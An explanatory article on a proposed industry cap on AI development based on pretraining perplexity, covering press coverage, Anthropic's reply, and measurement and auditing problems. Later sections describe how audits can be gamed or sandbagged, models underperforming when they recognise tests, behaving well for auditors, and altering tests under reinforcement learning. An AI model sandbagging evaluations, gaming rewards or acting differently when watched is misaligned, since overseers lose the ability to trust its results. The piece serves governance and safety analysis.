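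Stanciuc was clearer about the missing terms, writing in The Next Web that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. She quoted Pachocki and Altman, but compared the proposal with Altman's earlier remarks instead of just repeating his praise. Her weakest claim is that each drop in perplexity "bought new skills", because some of those skills came from post-training, while the scores barely moved. KIberblick was more careful, listing the same abilities in a table under a heading that means "what came with it, according to Pachocki".

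Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), as carried by the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle, says in its subheading that the limits could be based "partly" on perplexity, which leaves room for the "other measurements" Pachocki mentioned. Reuters quoted his full phrase in its article, but its headline mentions a single metric.

Pachocki's phrase "our ability" did not specify whose ability to monitor AI would have to improve before developers could pass a limit. Reporters also filled in this detail, probably without meaning to. Bloomberg wrote that the limits would hold until "researchers" had better ways to understand and monitor models, which suggests that progress anywhere in the field would be enough. Stanciuc wrote that they would hold until labs "truly understand what their models are doing". This makes the labs responsible for the improvement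 and sets a stricter condition than Pachocki did, since he asked only for a concrete milestone.

These reports contain no reply from a rival lab, which is understandable because Kaplan did not publish Anthropic's reply until 4 December, twelve days after the essay. But reporters could have cited Amodei's September appeal, as KIberblick did.

Outside reactions were also available before The Next Web published its report. Mowshowitz reprints two from X, one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, and one by a user called Tenobrus. Their post IDs show that Kokotajlo wrote about 50 minutes after Pachocki announced the essay, and Tenobrus about 95 minutes after. The Next Web's report came out some 13 hours later.

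The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 tagged the Reuters report "Perplexity AI", confusing the measure with the search company.

### Was it a speed limit?

Several outlets described the proposal as a way to control speed. KIberblick wrote in its headline that OpenAI wanted to measure the "tempo" of AI by perplexity, and a Pakistani technology site later called the proposal "OpenAI's Speed Limit". The labs encouraged this language. Pachocki hoped his essay would help build a scientific basis for "future pacing efforts", and Kaplan put "pacing" in the title of his reply.

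A common limit works differently from a speed limit, however. With L again standing for log-perplexity, and L₁ for the first limit, Pachocki's rule is

L ≥ L₁ until the safety milestone is met

whereas a speed limit would be

fall in L per month ≤ r

where r is the fastest fall allowed. Suppose a lab's best model is at 0.76 and the first limit is 0.70. Under the first rule, the lab may get to 0.70 in a month or in two years, but then it has to wait for the milestone. Under the second, with r set at 0.01, the lab needs at least six months to reach 0.70 and can then carry on at the same rate, even if nobody has learned to monitor its models.

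The two rules therefore guard against different dangers. A speed limit gives society time to adapt and safety researchers time to work, but it doesn't require the research to succeed. A common limit lets developers go as fast as they like until they reach it, and then allows further progress only if safety research has succeeded. This requirement is the main condition of Pachocki's proposal, and readers who think of the proposal as a speed limit will miss it.

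Stanciuc reported that OpenAI's newest models score "under 0.8", a rounded figure that can make them seem further from Pachocki's 0.68–0.70 window than they are. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 ("Heart of the Machine"), gives more exact scores of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for OpenAI's unreleased November model. Astra is 0.061 above the top of the window, and the unreleased model's score is 0.029 lower than Astra's, which closes nearly half of that gap.

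### Were rival labs looking at the same metric?

On 23 November the Media Copilot, a site about AI and journalism, wrote that rival labs "appear to be independently eyeing the same metric" to pace development. If true, this would have been bigger news than the essay, because labs could agree much more easily on a measure that several of them had chosen separately.

The claim appears in a picture caption in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The picture, which the site credits to ChatGPT, shows two neighbouring conference rooms with different company logos on the doors and matching dials on the screens inside. The caption describes the picture fairly well, but the article offers no evidence that the scene happened. According to the article, TechCrunch did not report that Anthropic or any other lab had agreed to adopt perplexity,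 and the next thing to watch was whether other labs would engage with the idea at all.

The site's AI writer drafted the article, and Romy Abu-Fadel edited it. The closest support for the caption is a sentence saying that Amodei "separately" proposed efforts to pace the frontier. The AI writer or a person may have read two separate calls for restraint as two separate choices of the same measure.

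Anthropic had in fact chosen other measures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, online by mid-September, proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a lab divides up its computing power. Anthropic also published its own figures for all three. These measures describe how a lab works, while perplexity describes a lab's model, so a company's scores on them need not reflect how strong its model is.

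A weaker version of the claim is true. Other labs also measured pretraining loss, which is a standard research tool, and Anthropic has figures for its own models going back to Claude 1 in 2023. But measuring it for research is not the same as proposing it as a limit. When Anthropic published its loss curve, Kaplan presented it as a response "in kind" to OpenAI, so even that step was not independent.

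Apart from the caption, the article is one of the more careful early accounts. Abu-Fadel and the AI writer pointed out that the essay sets no threshold, defines no milestone and has nobody to verify compliance. They also noted that Altman's praise did not make the proposal OpenAI policy, and advised other reporters to call it a proposal rather than an agreed standard. But they followed Pachocki in presenting perplexity as a possible benchmark for general intelligence, and did not mention post-training.

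### Did Anthropic say the limit would not work?

The second exaggerated claim appeared after Kaplan's reply. Faisal (2026) headlined his article "Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve and Says OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work", and in the opening paragraph he summarised Kaplan's answer as "the brake would not work".

Kaplan was much friendlier than that. He called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" and said he was "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing". He found three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit, but he wrote that a complete pacing regime "would need to mitigate" them, which suggests he thought loss might still be used.

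The headline also simplifies what OpenAI proposed. Kaplan mentions limits based on "loss and other measurements" in his summary of the proposal, and his objections apply most strongly to a limit on loss alone. A fairer headline would have been "Anthropic says a limit on loss alone would not work".

Faisal corrects the headline further down in the article, writing that Kaplan "does not reject coordination outright", supports sharing loss data, and wants to replace a single cap on loss with several measures. Anyone who read only the headline and the first paragraph would think that one of the two leading labs had rejected the other's proposal.

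机器之心 made a smaller version of the same mistake by calling Kaplan's drawbacks "fatal flaws". A fatal flaw is one that other measures cannot make up for, and Kaplan proposes measures to make up for these. The rest of the article is more balanced. It reports his praise for Pachocki, says that the two companies largely agree on the direction, and explains that Anthropic would keep pretraining loss as an early warning while also tracking other things. In a subheading, 机器之心 rightly asks why labs cannot use loss *alone* to decide when to brake.

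The article's main headline is about the three unreleased models that Anthropic revealed in its charts, not the proposal. The newest, from November, scores 186.3 on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, scores 179.4. The article quotes an analyst marvelling at the internal models and mentions people who wanted Google to publish its figures too.

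Ranking the labs is a natural way to report the charts, but it works against their purpose. Both labs released private data to help the industry slow down, and some readers used it to see who was ahead. A lower loss counts as a success in a ranking, but under Pachocki's proposal it brings a lab closer to the point where it must stop. If the lab with the lowest score gets the most public attention, publishing the scores could add to the pressure that a common limit is supposed to relieve. Keeping the scores secret would not remove that pressure, though, and would make any limit impossible to check.

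### What independent commentators added

The more useful analysis came from newsletters, researchers and posts on X. Mowshowitz strongly agreed that the field needs better ways to track progress and called perplexity "a good candidate for one such metric". His phrase allows for other metrics and is closer to Pachocki's wording than many of the headlines were. He also thanked OpenAI for publishing the data.

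Kokotajlo also thanked OpenAI, and added that this was more than Anthropic had done. He was right about loss curves, although Anthropic had published its three other measures in September. Anthropic published its loss curve within two weeks. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure made it easier for Anthropic to do the same, or pressured it to.

Tenobrus doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric for pacing, but thought it was much better than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on perplexity would capture at least the efficiency gains that show up in pretraining.

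Anthropic provided strong evidence of such efficiency on 4 December. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each. These included models that advanced the frontier, and many used far fewer. According to the article, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 operations as the threshold for frontier models, which carry extra safety duties, so some of the world's strongest models may fall below it.

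Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25. That would cover more models, but efficiency would wear it down in the same way. If labs needed a third as many operations each year to reach a given ability, the tenfold cut would be used up in

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The threefold rate is only an illustration. Pachocki fears a faster rate once AI systems do more of the research, and that would shorten the time further. As Kaplan pointed out, computing power still matters in other ways, because labs need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A count of the operations in one training run leaves out much of that computing.

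机器之心 reported comments by Elvis Saravia, a co-founder of the AI education group DAIR.AI, who welcomed the loss curves as far better than vague claims about benchmarks that developers can game. But he warned that loss misses improvements that come mainly from large-scale reinforcement learning, a caveat that Reuters had left out.

METR had already tested the link between loss and ability on 24 November, two days after OpenAI published its figures. According to 机器之心's summary of the analysis, OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public index on which AECI is based, has not accelerated comparably. The article concludes that there is no stable rate for converting between the two measures.

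This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read ability directly off a loss curve, but it doesn't show that pretraining has stopped mattering. Even a tenfold acceleration starts from a very low base, since OpenAI's loss had hardly moved before. Suppose that pretraining used to supply 10% of each year's gain in ability and post-training the other 90%. If the contribution from pretraining then grew in step with the faster fall in loss, and post-training carried on as before, the total yearly gain would be between

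0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.3 and 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.9

times what it was. Overall progress would speed up by 30% to 90%, much less than the loss curve suggests, even though pretraining was contributing more than ever.

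## Can perplexity be compared between labs, and could a lab game it?

Comparing two labs' perplexity scores fairly requires a common unit and a common test text. Converting the scores to a common unit takes only simple arithmetic, but the labs have no common text yet. A limit would also give labs a reason to make their models look worse at prediction than they are, and outsiders would need deep access to detect this.

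### Different tokens

On the day Pachocki's essay appeared, LessWrong user David Manheim raised the problem that perplexity per token depends on how a lab splits text into tokens. Anthropic's tokenizer, the software that does the splitting, produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token then covers less text and is easier to predict on average, so Anthropic's loss per token is lower for a model of the same skill. If both companies accepted the same per-token limit without adjustment, Anthropic would have to stop at a weaker model.

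Suppose that two labs test their models on the same passage of 1,000 characters:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Total loss | 200 nats | 200 nats |
| Loss per character | 0.20 nats | 0.20 nats |

A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. Both models give the passage the same probability, e^−200, and could compress it to the same size, about 36 bytes, but B seems much closer to any fixed limit. If the limit were 0.60 nats per token, a lab could keep improving A until its total loss had fallen by 25%, to 150 nats, but would have to stop improving B after a fall of only 4%, to 192 nats.

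Dividing the total by the length of the text in characters or bytes removes the difference:

loss per byte = loss per token × (tokens in the text ÷ bytes in the text)

English letters and most characters in program code take one byte each, so both labs score 0.20 nats per byte. A limit of 0.16 nats per byte would allow each lab the same 20% cut. It would also prevent a lab from raising its score simply by switching to longer tokens.

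*Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) lists three things that make equally capable models score differently: tokenizer design, vocabulary size and the choice of test text. Converting scores to a per-byte measure corrects for the first two but not for the choice of text.

Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that adjusting the scores would not be hard, and they are right about the arithmetic. If OpenAI published the average number of bytes per token in its test text, anyone could convert its scores, including the 0.68–0.70 window, into units that don't depend on its tokenizer.

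Manheim accepted that Pachocki's wording leaves room for an adjustment. But he thought that people trying in good faith to agree on a common rule would not leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair. That standard is reasonable for a finished rule but harsh for an essay in which Pachocki raises the problem himself. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the difficulty of comparing labs first among four challenges that Pachocki names. Still, Manheim had reason to be concerned, because without the adjustment the rule would favour the company that proposed it. A rival could reasonably want to settle the units before discussing anything else.

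OpenAI's own curve may have the same problem. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for the company's change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o moved to o200k, which has a vocabulary about twice as large and tends to split text into fewer, longer tokens. If o200k needed 5% fewer tokens for the test code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. The flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 could then hide a modest improvement. The switch to o200k came too early to explain the steep fall in 2026.

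### Different test texts

Kaplan pointed out a harder problem when he published Anthropic's loss curve. The Rupture Brief reports that each lab measures loss on its own codebase, and even in nats per byte, the score depends on how predictable that code is. Almost any model would do well on near-identical configuration files but worse on unusual research code. The floor H, the part of the loss that no model can remove, therefore differs from lab to lab.

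According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, says that only the slopes are. But slopes can mislead if the labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose labs A and B both cut their total loss on the passage by 10%, from 200 to 180 nats, but A divides the passage into fewer tokens. A's score per token might fall by 0.08 and B's by 0.0625, so A's line on a chart would drop 28% faster for the same progress. Comparing percentage falls solves this if the labs use the same text. With different texts, a lab whose text has a high floor will show a smaller percentage fall for the same advance, because less of its loss is removable. Timing is the safest thing to compare, since a sudden bend in a curve is visible in any of these units.

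As a first step, Mowshowitz wanted every leading lab to publish its perplexity scores, even if they couldn't be compared between labs. He thought the change from one model to the next within a family mattered most at first. That trend can show that progress is accelerating, but a limit requires more because it must specify where each lab has to stop.

Labs could try to avoid the problem by setting each one's limit relative to its own best model. Suppose a leading lab's best model needs 200 nats for our passage, a follower's needs 220, and both labs agree to stop after a further 5% cut. The leader could go down to 190, but the follower would have to stop at 209, which is still worse than the leader's current 200. Followers would have little reason to sign the agreement.

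### What a shared test would need

Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, don't think comparing perplexity between labs is a serious obstacle. They think a reasonable third party could "pretty easily" make a shared dataset for all the leading companies.

Ivanov has already done something similar on a small scale in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Ivanov tested the base models (models as they stand after pretraining) behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. They ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Ivanov corrected the scores for differences between tokenizers and used only text from after every model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The three mixtures of text covered web pages, code and miscellaneous material, and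 each combined three datasets.

Scores on the three mixtures correlated strongly, while scores on single datasets sometimes agreed less well. A shared test should therefore draw on many sources. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI, argued that testing on code distorts OpenAI's curve, because developers have focused more on code when training recent models. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from working out how much code to include. A model could therefore improve at predicting code without improving as much at anything else.

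Ivanov found that the choice of text made little difference to the results, which is some reassurance. But the models tested differ enormously in size, and a wide range of ability produces a strong correlation even when individual scores are slightly off. The proposed limits depend on differences of a few hundredths of a nat between very strong models, so a distortion too small to matter in Ivanov's study could still put a lab in breach of a limit.

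The sample would also have to be large, unlike OpenAI's. Suppose the loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats. The standard error of the average, a measure of how far it would typically move if the testers had picked other text of the same kind, is then

1.5 / √N

for N independent tokens. With 10,000 tokens it is 0.015, nearly as wide as Pachocki's whole window of 0.02. With a million tokens it is 0.0015. Tokens from the same program are not independent, so a real test would need more than this. Two models tested on the same small text are easier to compare with each other, because an unusually hard passage tends to raise both scores.

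Keeping the test text secret matters because a lab that knew it might train its model to predict that text badly, so that the model seemed further from the limit. With an ordinary benchmark, testers worry about the opposite, that a lab will train on the answers and get a better score than it deserves. Accidental contamination would still be a problem under a limit, but it would hurt the lab itself, because a model trained on text the lab's web crawler had picked up would seem closer to the limit than it was.

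New text prevents accidental contamination only for a while, since next year's models will have later training cutoffs. Whoever runs the test would have to keep the text private indefinitely or replace it regularly. After each replacement, someone would need to run several older models on both versions to learn how the old and new scores correspond. The text also shouldn't be written by any lab's model, because that lab's next model might predict it unusually well.

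A secret test is harder for outsiders to check. Ivanov published the code for the study but left out the scraped text for copyright reasons. Other researchers can ask Ivanov for the original text or collect it again, though the new copy may not be identical. They could do neither with a secret test, so the labs would have to trust whoever keeps it not to choose text that favors one of them.

Someone also has to run the model on the secret text. Sending the text to the labs would reveal it, while sending the models to the keeper would mean handing over the labs' most valuable property. A computer that both sides trust, and that reports only the result, would avoid both problems, but it would have to be powerful enough to run the largest models. Ivanov left out one open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it did not fit on the available machine.

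### Raising the score on purpose

Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches AI safety, commented under Manheim's post that perplexity is "very Goodhartable". He was referring to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. He thought a lab could easily raise its model's perplexity while doing only trivial harm to the abilities the lab cared about.

This is plausible because the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, which has no upper bound. A few terrible predictions can therefore greatly raise the average loss of a model that predicts everything else well. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives probability zero to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. In a milder version, one token in every 1,000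 contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of one in a billion. The loss on each is −ln(10⁻⁹), or 20.7 nats, which adds about 0.02 to the average. That is the full width of Pachocki's window, yet the defect would hardly affect most of the model's work.

Low scores are much harder to fake than high ones. A model can give unseen text a high probability only by predicting it well, so if OpenAI reported its scores honestly and kept the test text out of training, they are good evidence that its models predict code well. A limit would depend on high scores as evidence that a model is weak, and that evidence is much less reliable. In the first published experiment, which supports Stein-Perlman, edwinagnew__ and Angelou (2026) raised a small open model's perplexity without lowering its score on a maths test (*How to cheaply sandbag a perplexity audit*).

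Manheim agreed that a lab could trivially sabotage its perplexity on a particular dataset, but he thought a pretrained model's perplexity was otherwise harder to game than most other plausible metrics. Both men could be right, since a measure can be easy to game and still be better than the alternatives. On a test of a finished model's abilities, a lab can train the model to fail selected tasks, and a model that recognises the test might underperform without being told to. A freshly pretrained model has not been trained to act as an agent, so spoiling its predictions would probably take deliberate work by engineers, which leaves traces in code and data. Larsen and colleagues also consider perplexity less gameable than a company's promise to write a viable safety case, because it is a concrete number.

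### Choices that are not cheating

A perplexity score can also change when nobody is trying to game it. According to oaoage, Kaplan warns that how a lab sets up training and formats the test can affect the score.

The length of the test passages shows how much formatting can matter. At the start of a program a model has little to go on, but later it has seen the variable names and the style. Suppose it averages a loss of 1.0 on the first 500 tokens of each passage and 0.65 on the rest. If the testers cut the code into passages of 1,000 tokens, the average is

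(500 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.65) / 1,000 ≈ 0.83

With passages of 10,000 tokens it is

(500 × 1.0 + 9,500 × 0.65) / 10,000 ≈ 0.67

The same model tested on the same code would be well short of Pachocki's window in one test and already past it in the other. The labs could prevent this by agreeing on a written procedure that fixes the length of the passages and what the model is given before each one.

Training choices are harder to standardise, because a lab may have good reasons for them. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company stops training only for next-token prediction. It might train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words in the middle of a text. Such a model could be very capable and still do badly on a test of next-token prediction. A company could also adopt an odd tokenizer, or train on data that worsens perplexity in a way that is hard to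 undo. In each case an inspector would struggle to tell gaming from ordinary research, and enforcing a rule that forbids only intentional gaming would require judging the company's motives.

An inspector could avoid part of this question by scoring the model after what Larsen and colleagues call elicitation, a short extra round of training meant to bring out abilities that a developer has hidden. If a little training on next-token prediction sharply lowered the loss, the lower figure would be the better guide to the model's ability, whatever the developer had intended. Elicitation would not work for changes to the model that are hard to undo.

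The rule would also have to specify which version of a model to test. Developers save many versions during training, and some developers could reasonably wait until a late stage to train on their best code. A version tested before that stage would have a higher loss than one tested after it, even though both would lead to the same finished model.

### Who would check the score?

The Rupture Brief objects that each lab would score itself. A lab would therefore choose the text, the format and the version of the model. Larsen and colleagues write that without technically competent auditors, everyone would be relying on the companies' good faith.

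To confirm a score, outside evaluators would have to run the pretrained model on text the lab had not seen. They would need only the probability the model gave to each correct token, not a copy of the model. A full list of these probabilities would be more useful than the average because it would expose crude tricks such as the missing Z, where a few tokens would account for a suspicious share of the total loss.

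A limit on development would have to cover unreleased models too. Otherwise a lab could submit a weaker model and keep its strongest for internal use. The evaluators would also need a record of all large training runs and a way to confirm that the model they tested was the one the lab went on to use.

Detecting subtler gaming would require still more access. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to read the pretraining algorithms and datasets, and possibly to do elicitation. The algorithms and datasets are among a lab's most closely guarded secrets, and anyone who understands them well enough to spot a trick can probably also learn from them. A lab would want strict guarantees that its auditors would not pass on what they saw, especially if they also inspected its competitors.

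Evaluators could also compare the score with the strength of the finished model. Kaplan notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If a lab's model were much stronger than expected from its loss, evaluators would have a reason to look more closely. The mismatch would not prove gaming, because an honest advance in reinforcement learning could also cause it.

Some of this access may already exist. METR studied the pace of AI research at Anthropic and published a redacted report. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, strongly suspected the unredacted version contained the equivalent perplexity scores. Calvin said he had no private information. If he was right, an outside group could examine the numbers before a lab was ready to publish them. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan's post also mentions evaluators embedded in labs and suggests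 that regulators' scrutiny might deter gaming.

Larsen and colleagues would support the limit even though labs might game it, provided a reasonable third party decided disputed cases. They think people would probably notice egregious gaming and could then improve the standard. Improving the standard may be harder than noticing the gaming, because a lab that benefits from a loophole has a reason to resist closing it and, under a purely voluntary agreement, could refuse the new version. The labs would do better to agree in advance that the third party can change the test without each lab's consent.

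## Would a limit on perplexity limit what models can do?

If the labs agreed on a test and nobody gamed it, a limit on perplexity would hold back pretraining, but labs could still improve their models in post-training. The limit would therefore probably slow the growth of AI's abilities without stopping it. Critics disagree about how large the slowdown would be and whether the progress that continued would be more dangerous.

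### The case for limiting loss

Pachocki argues that post-training mostly draws out intelligence that a model gained in pretraining. If he is right, a lab that cannot improve its pretraining will eventually have little left to draw out, and a limit on loss will then limit everything that labs build on their pretrained models.

Kaplan accepts part of this, calling loss "an excellent research tool" because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. 机器之心 lists Pachocki's other reasons for choosing loss. It covers a wide range of abilities in one number and saturates more slowly than an ordinary benchmark score. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. A lab can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so the lab could stop before building a capable agent.

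Kaplan also thinks loss reflects a model's abilities far better than the computing power used to train it does. He believes training methods have improved so quickly that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any training run, even if it didn't restrain its research.

A limit on loss would also restrict labs more now than it would have two years ago. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's scores. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, OpenAI would need about two and a half months to get from the 0.732 of its unreleased November model to the top of Pachocki's 0.68–0.70 window, compared with almost a year and a half at the older rate.

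### How Anthropic scores finished models

Kaplan's main objection depends on AECI, Anthropic's combined benchmark score, which covers everything a model has learned by the end of training. Anthropic based it on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a public index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

A simple average of benchmark results would not work. Developers don't test every model on every benchmark, so a model with results only from easy tests would look too strong. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, Anthropic instead uses item response theory, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In its standard form,

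expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer adjusts all these values until the expected scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Anthropic can then estimate C for a model that has taken only some of the tests, which include its own internal benchmarks as well as outside ones.

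If a is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, models with abilities of 127, 137 and 149 would be expected to score 21%, 43% and 71% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 100, the two stronger models would score 98% and 99%, which is too close to distinguish them well. Anthropic therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests to keep AECI useful.

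### Similar loss, different abilities

Kaplan compared the AECI scores of several models with their pretraining losses. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reports from his post. oaoage and Faisal report the same figures, apart from rounding. The losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
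| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, whose models it scored, but Epoch AI's public index gives similar results. The index scores o1 at 142.67 and o3 at 147.06, with a 90% confidence interval for o3 of about 145 to 149. Even the bottom of that range is well above the 137 that Anthropic gives GPT-4.5.

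A limit at 0.88 would therefore have barred GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Moving the limit would not have helped. At 0.903 it would have barred o3 too, but allowed o1, which is also stronger than GPT-4.5. Barring o1 as well would have required a limit above 0.904, which would also have barred GPT-4o, the weakest of the four.

Faisal quotes Kaplan's explanation that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A lab can infer from a low loss that a model will have at least a certain level of ability. To cap ability, the labs would need to know that a model with a loss above the limit cannot exceed some level. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 suggests that they cannot infer this from loss, because large-scale reinforcement learning added 22 points while the loss barely changed.

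One objection to this comparison is that OpenAI trained o1 and o3 heavily to reason but released GPT-4.5 without that training. If reinforcement learning had added the same 22 points to GPT-4.5, it would have scored 159. The limit would have prevented this stronger model as well as GPT-4.5. Kaplan's figures show that loss is a poor way to rank finished models, but a better pretrained model may still be a better starting point for the same post-training.

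His examples also come from 2024 and early 2025, when pretraining was improving slowly. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and then stayed at 0.279 for the three Sonnets. It had dropped to 0.250 by April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. For Anthropic's later models, 机器之心 gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
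|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Here models with lower loss mostly have higher AECI scores. The exception is the August internal model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points less, a gap that could be noise. Across the seven models, the correlation between loss and AECI is about −0.95. This result is much more favorable to Pachocki's proposal than the first table. But Anthropic was improving both its pretraining and its post-training during these months, so loss and AECI would have moved together even if most of the gains in AECI came from post-training.

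### How much would a cap slow progress?

Ivanov tried to separate the two effects, using the 19 open-weight reasoning models whose perplexity he had measured. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the public index from its loss and its release date:

score = k + b × loss + c × date

Ivanov estimated c, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast. He concluded that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if his results also apply to the leading labs. At these rates, a 12-point gain like the one from GPT-4.5 to o3 would take about 21 months under a cap instead of 11.

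Ivanov's equation fits the data well, explaining 90% of the variation in scores. But it describes labs that were free to improve pretraining and often did. Under a cap they would move money and researchers to post-training, and progress at a fixed loss could speed up, which is why he says "at most". The equation could also overestimate progress under a cap. Developers of open-weight models can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so some of their gains at a fixed loss may come from someone else's pretraining. A cap that applied to everyone would remove that source of gains.

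Kaplan's figures suggest that the leading labs have at times improved much faster than Ivanov's estimate. The Sonnets gained 10.5 points in eight months without any change in loss, a rate of about 16 points a year. OpenAI gained 22 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, or about 24 a year. During these months, labs first used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, so they may have found the easiest gains first. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by about 90% in April 2024, and noted that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat at the time.

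Mowshowitz reached a similar view without a model, writing that perplexity misses "at least half the picture". A cap that halved the speed of progress could still be worth having, and Ivanov thinks that might even be the right amount of slowdown.

Progress under a cap might not hold steady at half speed, however. Larsen and colleagues think it is plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for labs to build a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone. Such a system could then most likely build smarter AI despite the cap. But they say it is unclear how much further post-training can go without better pretraining. If post-training soon stops producing gains, a limit on loss will also limit ability. Otherwise, the cap may only modestly delay the recursive self-improvement that Pachocki wants labs to control.

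### Would labs turn to riskier training?

Kaplan argues that a cap on pretraining alone could make development more dangerous by pushing labs towards reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, he expects labs to apply much more intense reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper pretrained models. They might also add ordinary next-token prediction to that later stage, which would continue pretraining where the cap doesn't apply.

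The danger comes from reinforcement learning, in which a lab builds an "environment", a set of tasks with a rule for awarding points, and trains the model to score as highly as possible. If a coding environment awards points whenever a program passes its tests, a model can learn to alter the tests instead of fixing the program, and more training reinforces this behavior. Anthropic runs thousands of environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue scores instead of doing what people want. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

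Kaplan also published results from an automated alignment audit, in which software looks for behaviour that conflicts with what people intend. The four models went through post-training in the same batch. Lower scores are better, and 机器之心 lists them from the smallest and weakest pretrained model to the largest and strongest:

| Model | Misaligned behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
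| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The score falls by about 16% from the first model to the last. Kaplan interprets this as a sign that a more intelligent pretrained model generalises better from alignment training, in that it can learn the principle behind the examples and apply it in new situations. A cap on pretraining would deprive labs of that benefit.

oaoage reports that Kaplan calls his evidence preliminary and circumstantial, and that he says there is still no solid science of alignment. Four unrelated scores would fall in this exact order by chance once in 24 tries. He also points out that Fable 5.2 had the highest score for evaluation awareness, meaning that it may have been better at recognising that it was being tested. Some of its good behaviour could have been for the auditors' benefit.

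This evidence also doesn't directly test the claim about a cap. Anthropic compared pretrained models of different strength after similar post-training, but Kaplan's warning is about a weak pretrained model that catches up with a strong one through much more reinforcement learning. To test it, a lab would have to train two models to the same AECI score, one with stronger pretraining and the other with much more reinforcement learning, and then audit both. The incidents with flawed environments make his warning plausible, but they don't show which model would be safer.

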